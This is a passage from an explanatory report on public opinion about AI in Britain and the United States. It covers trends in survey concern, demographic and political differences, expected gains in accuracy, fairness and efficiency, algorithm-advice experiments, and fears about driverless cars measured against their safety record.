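The 2022 survey had covered six of these uses, all except language models and mental health chatbots. Between the two surveys, the share of people who saw benefit stayed about the same for five of the six and rose slightly for facial recognition. The institute reports that concern rose significantly for all six, while NatCen reports a significant rise for only five, the exception being driverless cars. Concern rose most for welfare assessment, from 44% to 59% of people. The average net score fell from 1.58 to 1.34 for cancer scans, from 1.23 to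 1.17 for facial recognition, and from just above zero to just below it for robotic care assistants.

In the 2024 survey, benefit still outweighed concern for three of the six uses: cancer scans, facial recognition and loans. The institute's summary gives the 2022 number as five, all except driverless cars. But a later passage in the same report describes welfare assessment as already negative in 2022, which would make it four. The number fell by either one or two, depending on which passage is right.

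The institute advises caution about all these comparisons because it surveyed different people each time and chose them differently. The first survey covered Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom, but this cannot have mattered much because only 4% of the second sample lived in Northern Ireland. Even if all of them had been concerned about welfare assessment, and opinion in Britain had not changed, the total would have risen only from 44% to about 46%. The questionnaire is a more plausible source of error. The 2024 list was shorter but included two kinds of chatbot missing from the 2022 list, and rating an unpopular chatbot could have affected how people rated everything else. The published comparison does not rule this out.

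There does not seem to be a third survey yet, as slides from the Ada Lovelace Institute in October 2025 describe only two. The institute's more recent polling is about regulation and does not update the ratings of benefit and concern. In that polling, 89% of the public said they want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to the technology news site TechRound.

### Income, ethnicity, sex and age

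Low income is one of the most consistent predictors of worry in the British data. The Ada Lovelace Institute defined it as a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size. For most uses, net benefit scores were significantly lower among people on low incomes than among others, even after accounting for age, sex, education, ethnicity and digital skills. The institute suggests that they may expect biased decisions about welfare benefits and loans, on which their finances depend, but the survey did not test that explanation. Language models are an exception, with 42% of people on low incomes concerned about them, compared with 47% of the public.

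People with few digital skills were also less concerned than average about language models (38%), but far fewer of them saw any benefit (41% against 63%). They seem more indifferent than afraid, though a poll that measured only concern would have counted them as content.

Differences in attitude between ethnic groups depend heavily on how AI is used. Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. The 18-point gap between Black respondents and the public is much larger than the margin of error of about 7 points for the 198 Black people surveyed. Welfare assessment concerned 71% of Black respondents and 59% of the public. Yet 80% of both Black and Asian respondents thought language models were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. The institute cites evidence that police facial recognition disproportionately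 harms people of colour. Their greater concern about it therefore seems to reflect that particular risk rather than a general dislike of AI.

Women worry more than men almost everywhere pollsters have looked. In June 2026, the ONS found that 42% of women and 34% of men saw more risks than benefits in AI, and that 31% of women and 41% of men expected to benefit from it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, men had higher net scores for nearly every use. The gap dates back to at least 2016, when Ipsos MORI found that men were more likely than women to see more benefit than risk.

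Young people in Britain are more hopeful about AI than older people, but no less worried. In an ONS survey, 47% of people aged 16 to 29 said AI would benefit them, compared with 16% of those aged 70 and over, but the share who saw more risks than benefits did not differ by age. King's College London found that Gen Z (born from the late 1990s onwards) uses AI more regularly than millennials or baby boomers, but is also more inclined to see risks and to limit its own use. Older people's views depend on how the technology is used. Those aged 65 and over gave language models and driverless cars lower net scores than younger people did, while people over 55 were more favourable than others towards cancer scans and police facial recognition.

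The link between education and attitudes to machine learning may have reversed since 2016. That year, people with degrees were about twice as likely as people without qualifications to see more benefit than risk in it. In the 2024 survey, graduates had lower net scores than non-graduates for most uses. Only the 2024 comparison adjusts for income and digital skills, so it may simply show that graduates are more sceptical than non-graduates with similar incomes and skills. Finding out whether the link has changed would require a fresh analysis of the 2016 answers.

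### Politics

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, used the same 2024 survey to compare people with different political views. They placed respondents on two standard scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, and compared the third of respondents nearest each end. "Authoritarian" here means putting social order before personal freedom. The figures are average net benefit scores.

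| Use | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
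| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Politics makes almost no difference to opinions of automation in cancer scans, but a large difference when the state uses a machine to police people or decide what they receive. The left and the right mostly see similar benefits, but the left is more worried. For example, 36% of people on the left and 35% on the right thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, while 68% on the left and 59% on the right were concerned about them. Sippy and colleagues still found these differences after controlling for income, age, education, ethnicity and digital skills, but describe the relationships as fairly weak.

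In earlier Pew surveys, Republicans in the United States were slightly more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to text that a blog reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%. More recent polls suggest that Democrats have overtaken Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. YouGov asked a different question, so some of the gap may come from asking about "very serious" risks rather than from a change since 2025.

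Trust in the government has shifted in the same direction. Pew Research Center asked people in 2024 and again in February 2026 whether they had confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains most of the change.

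### Differences between countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with only 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten adults were mainly excited in any country, even where few were concerned.

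Pew surveyed most of its American respondents online and people in most other countries by telephone or in person. People may admit less worry to an interviewer than on a web form, which would exaggerate how much more Americans worry. This cannot explain the whole gap, because Pew interviewed Italians and Greeks by telephone and Brazilians at home, and they were about as worried as Americans. Wealth does not explain the differences well either. People in richer countries had generally heard more about AI, but South Koreans were less worried than Brazilians, whose country is much poorer.

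Older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries, and in many countries women were more likely than men to be concerned. People with less education and people who spent less time online also tended to be less enthusiastic. The sharp rise in worry among young Americans therefore doesn't fit the usual pattern, at least as of 2025.

Ipsos asks people in 32 countries whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous, and that they make them excited. People can agree with both. In 2026, an average of 50% were nervous and 51% were excited. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited, with excitement down 8 points in a year. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as the more anxious English-speaking countries.

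Opinion of AI has improved in some countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites earlier Ipsos results in which the average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, although the share in Britain was falling. AI is still a common worry. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, in which just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named immigration or energy security.

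### Why worry rose

The most obvious cause is the arrival of new products. ChatGPT was released in late November 2022, and American concern jumped between a survey two weeks later and the one the following summer. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares answers from before and after the boom in systems that generate text and images. Acceptance fell significantly in five of seven scenarios, and the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%. The scenarios included decisions on releasing prisoners, hiring staff and stopping a patient's therapy, so people had become warier of uses that have little to do with chatbots.

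The British figures on welfare assessment fit this pattern. Few people had heard of this use of AI in 2024, and awareness had not risen much since 2022, so the 15-point rise in concern can hardly have come from anything people learned about how benefit offices use AI. Unless changes to the survey caused the rise, people must have come to see AI in general more negatively, and that affected how they judged a use most of them had not heard of.

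The launch of ChatGPT is a good explanation for the change in American concern in 2023, but a poor one for the changes since 2024 in Britain and among young Americans. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT grew from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center, while overall concern stayed level. In Britain, the ONS measure, which began a year after ChatGPT appeared, stayed level between November 2023 and August 2024, then rose by 13 points by June 2026.

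News coverage could fill some of this gap, since the American framing experiment with the Pandora's box text showed that a short passage can shift support. But none of these surveys recorded what respondents had read or watched, and coverage tends to increase when products appear, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Ada Lovelace Institute provides slight evidence. It found that people who had heard of a use generally gave it a higher net score than people who had not, except for police facial recognition and language models, which both get a lot of news coverage. Perhaps people who hear of these two uses also hear about their faults. But driverless cars get just as much attention, and people who had heard of them rated them more highly.

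Experience may also have made people more worried. The third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that pessimism about AI's effect on society had grown alongside understanding and use. Jack Stilgoe, who worked on the King's College London survey, argues that companies are wrong to assume that the people most familiar with a technology will like it most. People's experience of AI also includes its possible harms. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 61% of the public said they had come across false information online that AI might have produced, and 58% said the same of deepfakes (faked images or videos of real people). At least a fifth could not tell whether AI was responsible. Among people aged 18 to 24, the figure for deepfakes was 85%, though only 73 people of that age took part. The report gives no matching figures for 2022, so it cannot show whether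 such encounters caused the rise in concern.

Britons have grown more worried about AI, and disappointment alone would not explain this. Ipsos suggests that they are disappointed because AI has not lived up to the hype. Only 35% of them feel that it has profoundly changed their daily lives, compared with an average of 54% across the 32 countries. But if disappointment were the main cause of the worry, people should have stopped expecting benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute found their ratings of benefit steady up to 2024, and ONS found nearly as many people expecting to gain from AI in 2026 as in 2023.

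The evidence for distrust of the companies is stronger, at least where personal data is involved. In 2022, 38% of the British public worried that third parties might obtain personal information gathered by police facial recognition, and by 2024 the share had risen to 56%. For welfare assessment, the share who thought personal information would be less secure rose from 19% to 33%. Both rises are larger than most of the rises in general concern. In June 2026, King's College London found that 42% of people deliberately limited their use of AI, most often because of privacy and security. According to Ipsos, only 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their data.

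In the United States, however, distrust of companies is high but has not risen. In 2024, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and the figure was the same in February 2026. Over that period, distrust grew from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. This change may help explain why worry has become more common among Democrats than Republicans, but it cannot explain the 2023 jump in worry, which came before Pew's first figures on distrust.

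## What do people expect to gain in objectivity, accuracy and efficiency?

In its late 2024 survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked respondents to choose any number of possible benefits from a list for each of eight uses of AI. Speed or efficiency was the most common choice for six of the eight uses. Many people also expected fewer mistakes and less discrimination, though the share depended heavily on the task. Because respondents chose from a list, the figures are more useful for comparing uses than for showing which benefits people would have thought of themselves.

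### Accuracy

Doctors who read scans all day get tired, whereas a program processes the last scan the same way as the first. It can also draw on the records of far more patients than any doctor will meet. For cancer scans, 85% of respondents selected earlier detection as a benefit, 64% selected less human error, and 46% selected greater accuracy than a doctor.

The last two figures differ by 18 points, perhaps because a program can reduce mistakes without being better than the doctor. Suppose a doctor misses 10 cancers in 100 and a program misses 15. If their misses are unrelated and the hospital follows up every scan that either flags, only 1.5 cancers in 100 would be missed (0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015). In practice, the two would probably miss some of the same faint tumours, and following up more scans would cause more false alarms. Even so, someone could reasonably want the program as a second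 reader while doubting that it is better than the doctor.

People set a higher standard for a machine that takes over the job: it must do better than a competent human to be worth having. Ipsos MORI's participants in 2016 saw little point in using machine learning for things people already did well. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), an American law journal article, found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in a range of scenarios, especially when the algorithm had some practical advantage. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a Tony Blair Institute paper, recommends that the government apply a similar test, judging a system by whether it improves on "an imperfect status quo", not by whether it is free from error.

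Many of the participants who discussed driverless cars in 2016 wanted no accidents at all and would not accept a halving of deaths. Other people may not be judging performance. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in various settings split about equally. When they learned something about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it, but a significant number did not.

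### Whose advice people follow

Ticking a box costs nothing, so it is worth knowing whether people act on their belief that machines are accurate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested this by asking people for an estimate, giving them advice, and letting them revise the estimate. They measured how far people moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

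Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives the advice "163 pounds" and settles on 153 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The researchers found similar differences when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive a stranger would find a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). They call this preference algorithm appreciation. When they asked 119 other researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the average prediction was that people would prefer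 human advice.

In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose an algorithm when the alternative was another participant, and 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. However, seventy professionals who worked in American national security gave little weight to advice from any source, and with an algorithm's advice available they forecast less accurately than members of the public.

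These experiments show that the word "algorithm" makes advice more persuasive, but the human adviser was usually a stranger with no special knowledge. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. Logg's participants also had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm.

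Another possible reason for the disagreement, described in Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, is that people may accept algorithms when deciding for others but not for themselves. This explanation fits the dating experiment, in which participants were matchmakers, but is less convincing for the weight and song experiments, in which participants were trying to improve their own answers and could win money.

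Even people who prefer an algorithm's advice may underuse it. In an experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice combined 314 earlier guesses, while the human advice came from one person. The best strategy was to adopt the algorithm's answer outright (a weight of 1) and to move halfway towards the person's (a weight of 0.5). Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 against about 0.25, but fell further short of the best weight for the algorithm.

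### From matching faces to judging people

The Ada Lovelace Institute also gave respondents a list of concerns for each use. Comparing the two lists shows where people expect a machine to do better or worse than a human.

| Use | More accurate | Less accurate | Less discrimination | More discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 66% | 13% | 46% | 15% |
| Cancer risk from a scan | 46% | 23% | 32% | 21% |
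| Loan repayment risk | 30% | 25% | 44% | 16% |
| Robotic care assistants | 37% | 42% | 37% | 26% |
| Driverless cars | 32% | 43% | – | – |
| Welfare eligibility | 23% | 35% | 39% | 14% |
| Mental health chatbots | 7% | 49% | 27% | 12% |

For care robots, the first two columns give the shares of people who expected the robots to be more or less effective than carers at tasks such as lifting patients. The 46% for policing is a corrected reading, because the institute's full list prints the police benefits against the wrong labels. Matching the other figures to the institute's summary leaves 46% as the figure for discrimination.

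People expect the largest gain in accuracy when the task is to find a pattern and someone can check the answer. Examples are matching a face to a photograph and detecting cancer on a scan, where later tests can show whether the result was right. People expect less when the machine has to predict whether a borrower will repay, and less still when it has to decide whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot would suggest better treatment than a mental health professional. Driverless cars and care robots do not fit this order because they do not have to judge anyone's character or needs in the same way. But both move in the physical world, the trait that made machines seem most dangerous to participants in 2016.

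Research on prediction gives little support to doubts about algorithms judging people. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review from 2000 that combined 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Algorithms were 10% more accurate than human forecasters on average, and they outperformed the humans far more often than the reverse. This is a strong reason not to assume that a professional's impression of someone is more accurate than a formula. The finding applies less directly to welfare, where officials must apply the law to a person's circumstances as well as make predictions, and it doesn't show that any particular chatbot gives good advice.

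Logg and colleagues' dating experiment also seems to contradict the survey, because the label "algorithm" helped about as much there as it did for guessing weights. The most likely explanation is that the human alternatives differed. Participants in the experiment compared an algorithm with 48 strangers, whereas survey respondents compared a chatbot with a trained professional. People may think more highly of a machine when the alternative is an amateur matchmaker than when it is a therapist.

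### Objectivity

People who expect machines to be fairer than humans can argue that a loan program, for example, does not dislike an applicant's accent or do favours for friends. Human decision-makers often discriminate. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues cite an American experiment in which researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under different names. CVs with typically white names received 50% more responses than those with typically Black names.

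For loans, 44% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents expected less discrimination from a machine than from bank staff, and 16% expected more. The hopeful group is larger in every row of the table that has both figures. The welfare figures show that people don't treat fairness and accuracy as the same thing, since 39% expected less discrimination but only 23% expected more accurate decisions. On the other hand, 60% worried that the machine would be less able than welfare officers to take account of individual circumstances. Both the hope and the worry may arise because a program applies the same criteria to every claimant, which prevents favouritism but also stops it from considering circumstances that nobody thought to record.

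People may still think of a machine as objective after learning that it discriminates. Bigman and colleagues told American participants about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women because its screener systematically gave female applicants lower ratings. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 and the specialist's at 25.

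In a second experiment with the same story, average outrage was 61 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the human did. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59 against 75), which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The researchers found no significant difference in outrage among the first 240 or so participants, so they recruited more. Adding participants after looking at the results raises the risk of a false positive, but the finding held after a statistical correction and appeared again, with a smaller effect, among 1,503 people in Britain.

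An outrage score of 61 is still far from indifference. The gap in outrage could matter in court, though, because participants in another of the experiments were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than an employee, had discriminated. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm had reduced inequality than when their staff had.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) casts doubt on the explanation about motives. Across four studies, 1,252 participants attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same act. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so a disagreement between research groups cannot explain the reversal, and the short published abstract does not explain it either. People sometimes judge a biased algorithm more leniently than a biased person, but this should not be assumed.

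### Bias learned from records

A program can discriminate without any ill will. One that Amazon developed to screen CVs marked down applicants whose CVs contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. The company abandoned the program and said it had never used it. The Royal Society warned that a program trained on past hiring decisions can copy the preferences of the people who made them.

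Bigman and colleagues describe a less obvious way for a hiring program to become biased. An employer might train it on how long past staff had stayed, which seems more objective than a manager's opinion. If women had left sooner because the workplace was sexist or because they were seldom promoted, the program could learn to rate female applicants lower, even though every record it learned from was correct.

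The public seems to know that chatbots can be biased but not to expect bias in the tools used by banks or benefit offices. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 50% were concerned that language models would be biased because of the data used to train them. Only 14% to 16% were concerned that tools for welfare, policing or loans would discriminate more than staff do. Some of this gap comes from the wording, because the question about language models covered any bias, while the others covered only discrimination worse than that of staff. Someone who thinks a loan program is biased, but less so than a loan officer, would have no reason to select the concern about loans.

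Neither question tested what people know, but in the UK government's tracker in the summer of 2024, seven in ten adults said they knew little or nothing about how AI systems are trained. People who don't know that a system learns from past records have little reason to suspect that it will repeat the bias in those records, so this lack of knowledge probably explains some of the expected gain in fairness.

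People also expect less from AI in the workplace as a whole than in single decisions. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults, in which 25% agreed that AI would lead to more diversity and inclusion in the workforce and 45% disagreed. Among 506 business decision-makers, who would choose the systems, 54% agreed.

### Efficiency

Speed is the gain people most readily expect. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 89% thought facial recognition would make it faster and easier to find wanted criminals and missing people. Similarly, 58% expected faster and easier loan applications, and 52% expected faster welfare decisions. Driverless cars are an exception, because only 35% selected time savings as a benefit, while 63% selected easier travel for people who have difficulty driving.

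A machine can save time without being better than a professional. That would explain why 50% thought mental health chatbots would be a faster way to get support, but only 7% expected them to suggest more accurate treatment. Someone on a long waiting list may have no other help tonight, so a chatbot might still be useful to them even if it is no better than a competent human.

Between 25% and 51% of respondents, depending on the use, selected saving money on staff as a benefit. If a benefit office saves money by employing fewer officers, taxpayers may gain, but the officers do not. For welfare assessment, 43% of respondents saw the saving as a benefit and 45% were concerned about job cuts.

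### Who receives the gains

In April 2026, 65% of respondents to a King's College London survey in Britain thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7% thought society would share them fairly, and 6% thought they would go mainly to workers whose productivity improved. Employers were more likely to name these workers, at 17%, but 58% still named wealthy investors and large companies.

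American workers gave similar answers to a different question. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,533 people in the US workforce in June. 51% said widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, 6% said most or all of the benefit would go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit. Groundwork Collaborative is a progressive policy group with an interest in the subject, but this probably matters little because its results are close to the British ones.

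In Britain, 59% thought companies would spend the savings on more AI, and 15% thought they would hire people in new roles. The first answer also mentioned "further job losses", so people who were worried about jobs but had no view on how companies invest may have chosen it. A smaller majority of employers (51%) chose it too. Gilbert and Zandermann connect doubts that the gains will be shared with a wider distrust of democratic institutions. In their survey of 3,727 UK adults in mid-2025, 39% saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% as more of an opportunity.

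People want companies to use their profits from AI quite differently from how they expect companies to use them. Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree on How AI-Driven Gains* reports that 63% of Americans think companies should reinvest these profits in workers, as do 67% of institutional investors and analysts. Corporate leaders put research and development first (72%) and returns to shareholders second (54%). But between the spring and the summer, the share of leaders planning to lower prices for consumers rose from 29% to 40%, and the share planning severance pay and help with job searches for laid-off workers rose from 11% to 21% (Just Capital, 2026). If companies carry out these plans, lower prices would spread some of the gain beyond shareholders.

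Workers could also receive their share of the efficiency gains as time. When King's College London asked workers what they could do more of if AI took over the routine parts of their jobs, the most popular answers were learning new skills (22%), more flexible or shorter hours (21%) and more meaningful work (20%), but 26% expected none of the listed gains. That figure was 35% among workers without higher education, twice the share among graduates. Employers were much more confident, with 46% expecting their staff to learn new skills. In Groundwork Collaborative's survey, two-thirds of American workers thought AI would make work worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, rather than improve it by freeing time and helping with harder tasks.

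Some of this pessimism may reflect how little workers had gained so far. In *AI Skills for Life and Work*, Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) report that 21% of UK workers said AI had raised their productivity and 51% said it had made no difference. But they collected those answers in early 2024, when the tools were far weaker. Higher productivity does not necessarily bring higher pay. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* looked at American workers who felt they had gained the most productivity and were relatively optimistic about their job security. Only 14% of this small group said they had become more likely to ask for a raise.

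These surveys rarely ask whether patients will benefit. King's College London listed investors, companies, productive workers and society as a whole as possible winners, but not the people who use a service. The nearest evidence is from the UK government's 2024 tracker, in which 52% expected AI to have a positive effect on healthcare. Patients benefit directly when a program finds their cancer earlier, but they benefit from saved staff time only if the hospital spends that time on them. The tracker asked about healthcare in general, so its results don't show whether people expect hospitals to do that.

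## How much do people fear physical harm, and does the record bear them out?

In late 2024, 75% of the UK public were concerned about driverless cars, the highest figure for any of the eight uses of AI the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about. Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Yet Waymo, the American company with the longest published record of carrying passengers without a driver, has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. People seem to underestimate how safe these cars are, which partly explains the concern. They also demand more safety from a machine than from a person, and one company's good record in a few cities does not resolve every doubt.

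### Why machines that move seem dangerous

Ipsos MORI found that participants in the 2016 dialogues rated driverless cars the riskiest use of machine learning because they could easily picture a mistake injuring someone. They asked what a car would do if a dog ran out or a strong gust of wind blew. Some said they would feel out of control in such a moment even if they had seen good evidence that the car was safe. Past news may also have influenced their ratings, because an accident with a self-driving car was the only serious harm from machine learning that any of them had heard of.

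The Londoner who asked how a car could learn about accidents without having one raised a real difficulty. Developers can simulate crashes and keep a human at the wheel during road tests, but neither method covers everything that happens on a street.

People are fairly relaxed about trains that drive themselves, so movement alone does not explain the fear of physical harm. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that American drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains over those years, and less comfortable with driverless taxis and fully automated personal cars. A train can kill as easily as a car, but it runs on its own track, where little unexpected happens. The foundation surveyed only licensed drivers who knew something about vehicle automation, and their most common concern was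 a malfunction.

Drivers also know from experience how unpredictable roads are. In *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries. They started from the idea that people understand a new technology through what they already know. Someone who has swerved to avoid a cyclist will probably imagine a computer in the same position.

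A wrong diagnosis can also kill, yet participants in 2016 rated machine diagnosis a low risk. They trusted the Stanford cancer research, expected a doctor to check the result, and did not think misdiagnoses would be common enough to harm society as a whole. The doctor's check is probably the most important difference between machine diagnosis and driverless cars. A doctor may have days to question a program's reading of a scan, whereas a passenger has perhaps a second to notice that a car has not detected a child. A crash is also visible at once, while a missed tumour may come to light months later, when people may have forgotten which program read the scan.

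The belief that misdiagnoses would be rare was less well founded, since a program that many hospitals use could repeat one mistake on thousands of patients. Even so, the contrast with cars remained in 2024, when only 26% of the UK public thought a program for assessing cancer risk would be unreliable and cause delays, while 69% thought driverless cars would be unreliable.

Americans are now less comfortable with machines in medicine than the British participants were in 2016. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Unlike the British participants, they had not spent a day hearing about a successful cancer program. Most were open to AI in healthcare if a human reviewed its work, which had also reassured people in 2016.

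### What people expect to go wrong

The full wording of the option that 69% chose was that driverless cars would "not always work". That also describes a car that won't start in heavy rain, so the figure does not mean that 69% expect the cars to hurt people. On a separate option about accidents, 42% thought driverless cars would be more likely than human drivers to cause them, while 34% chose the statement in the list of benefits that they would be less likely to.

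Since 75% were concerned about the cars and only 42% expected more accidents, at least 33% of the public were concerned without selecting that option. Some of them may still fear a crash, because a person can expect fewer accidents overall and still dread being in one caused by a computer. But many also had other objections. 66% thought it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake, 57% thought the car's decisions would be harder to understand than a driver's, and 54% expected job cuts.

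Americans are also unsure about the overall effect on safety. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens from an opt-in panel, 34% expected road deaths and injuries to increase if driverless cars became widespread, 21% expected a decrease, and 29% did not know. Respondents were much more certain about which is safer to ride in now, with 65% choosing a car driven by an average person and only 7% a driverless car. When asked about 50 years from now, 34% chose the human-driven car and 30% the driverless one. Many people who distrust today's driverless cars apparently think the technology could eventually work.

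In the same survey, 62% said they would feel unsafe walking in a city with driverless cars, about the same as the 61% who would feel unsafe riding in one. Pedestrians have a particular reason to object, because they would bear some of the risk without having chosen to ride.

### Ten years of American surveys

The American Automobile Association (AAA) runs the longest series of surveys, asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

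| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 78% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| 2018 | 73% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fortune (2017) reported the first two figures, and Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported the next two. The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from Teslarati (2024), and the latest from InsideEVs.

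Fear rose by 10 points between late 2017 and the spring of 2018. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by such a car, and the news probably contributed to the rise, though the surveys did not ask people why they were afraid.

The fall from 73% in 2018 to 54% in 2021 is harder to interpret. In AAA's more recent surveys, many people say they are unsure (26% in 2025), and some of them might have said they were afraid if the only choices had been yes and no.

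The 13-point rise in 2023 is too large to be chance. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said AAA had not expected it but pointed to high-profile crashes. Those crashes mostly involved cars on sale to the public, which can steer and brake but need a driver to supervise them. No fully self-driving car was on the market, though consumers often believe otherwise, according to Teslarati. Part of the fear of driverless cars may therefore come from the failures of cars that still need a driver.

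The fall in the share of drivers who fear self-driving vehicles, from 66% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, could be due to chance. AAA's 2025 survey sampled 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book. If the 2024 sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is about 6 points. The share who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% over the same year, roughly back to its 2022 level of 15%. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who wanted carmakers to prioritize self-driving fell from 18% in 2022 to 13% in 2025.

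In February 2026, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they would be "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and another 28% said "not too" comfortable. Another 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. More than nine in ten had never ridden in one, according to *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Pew Research Center, 2026), so almost all of them were imagining the ride. By October, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Americans might be starting to view the cars more favorably.

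### Places with and without robotaxis

If familiarity reduces fear, people should be less afraid where robotaxis operate. HealthDay (2026) lists ten American cities with Waymo's service, all in the West (San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix) or the South (Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Atlanta).

In YouGov's May survey, 22% of people in the West were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. The gap is about twice the margin of error for groups of that size. But 33% were very worried in the South, which had seven of the ten cities with driverless car services, and 35% in the Midwest, which had none. Southerners may have had less time to get used to the cars, since most of their services are newer. The West may also differ in other ways, such as having more technology workers.

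Living near robotaxis does not seem enough to reassure people. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Most doubted that robotaxi services were safe, and only 5% had used one recently. Ardary's *Poll* (2026) reports that people in Texas support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

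People who have ridden in self-driving cars are much calmer about them. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% would feel comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. Riding may reassure people, but nervous people are also less likely to book a ride, and this survey cannot separate the two explanations. Only 7% of respondents had ridden in one, so national opinion comes almost entirely from people who have not.

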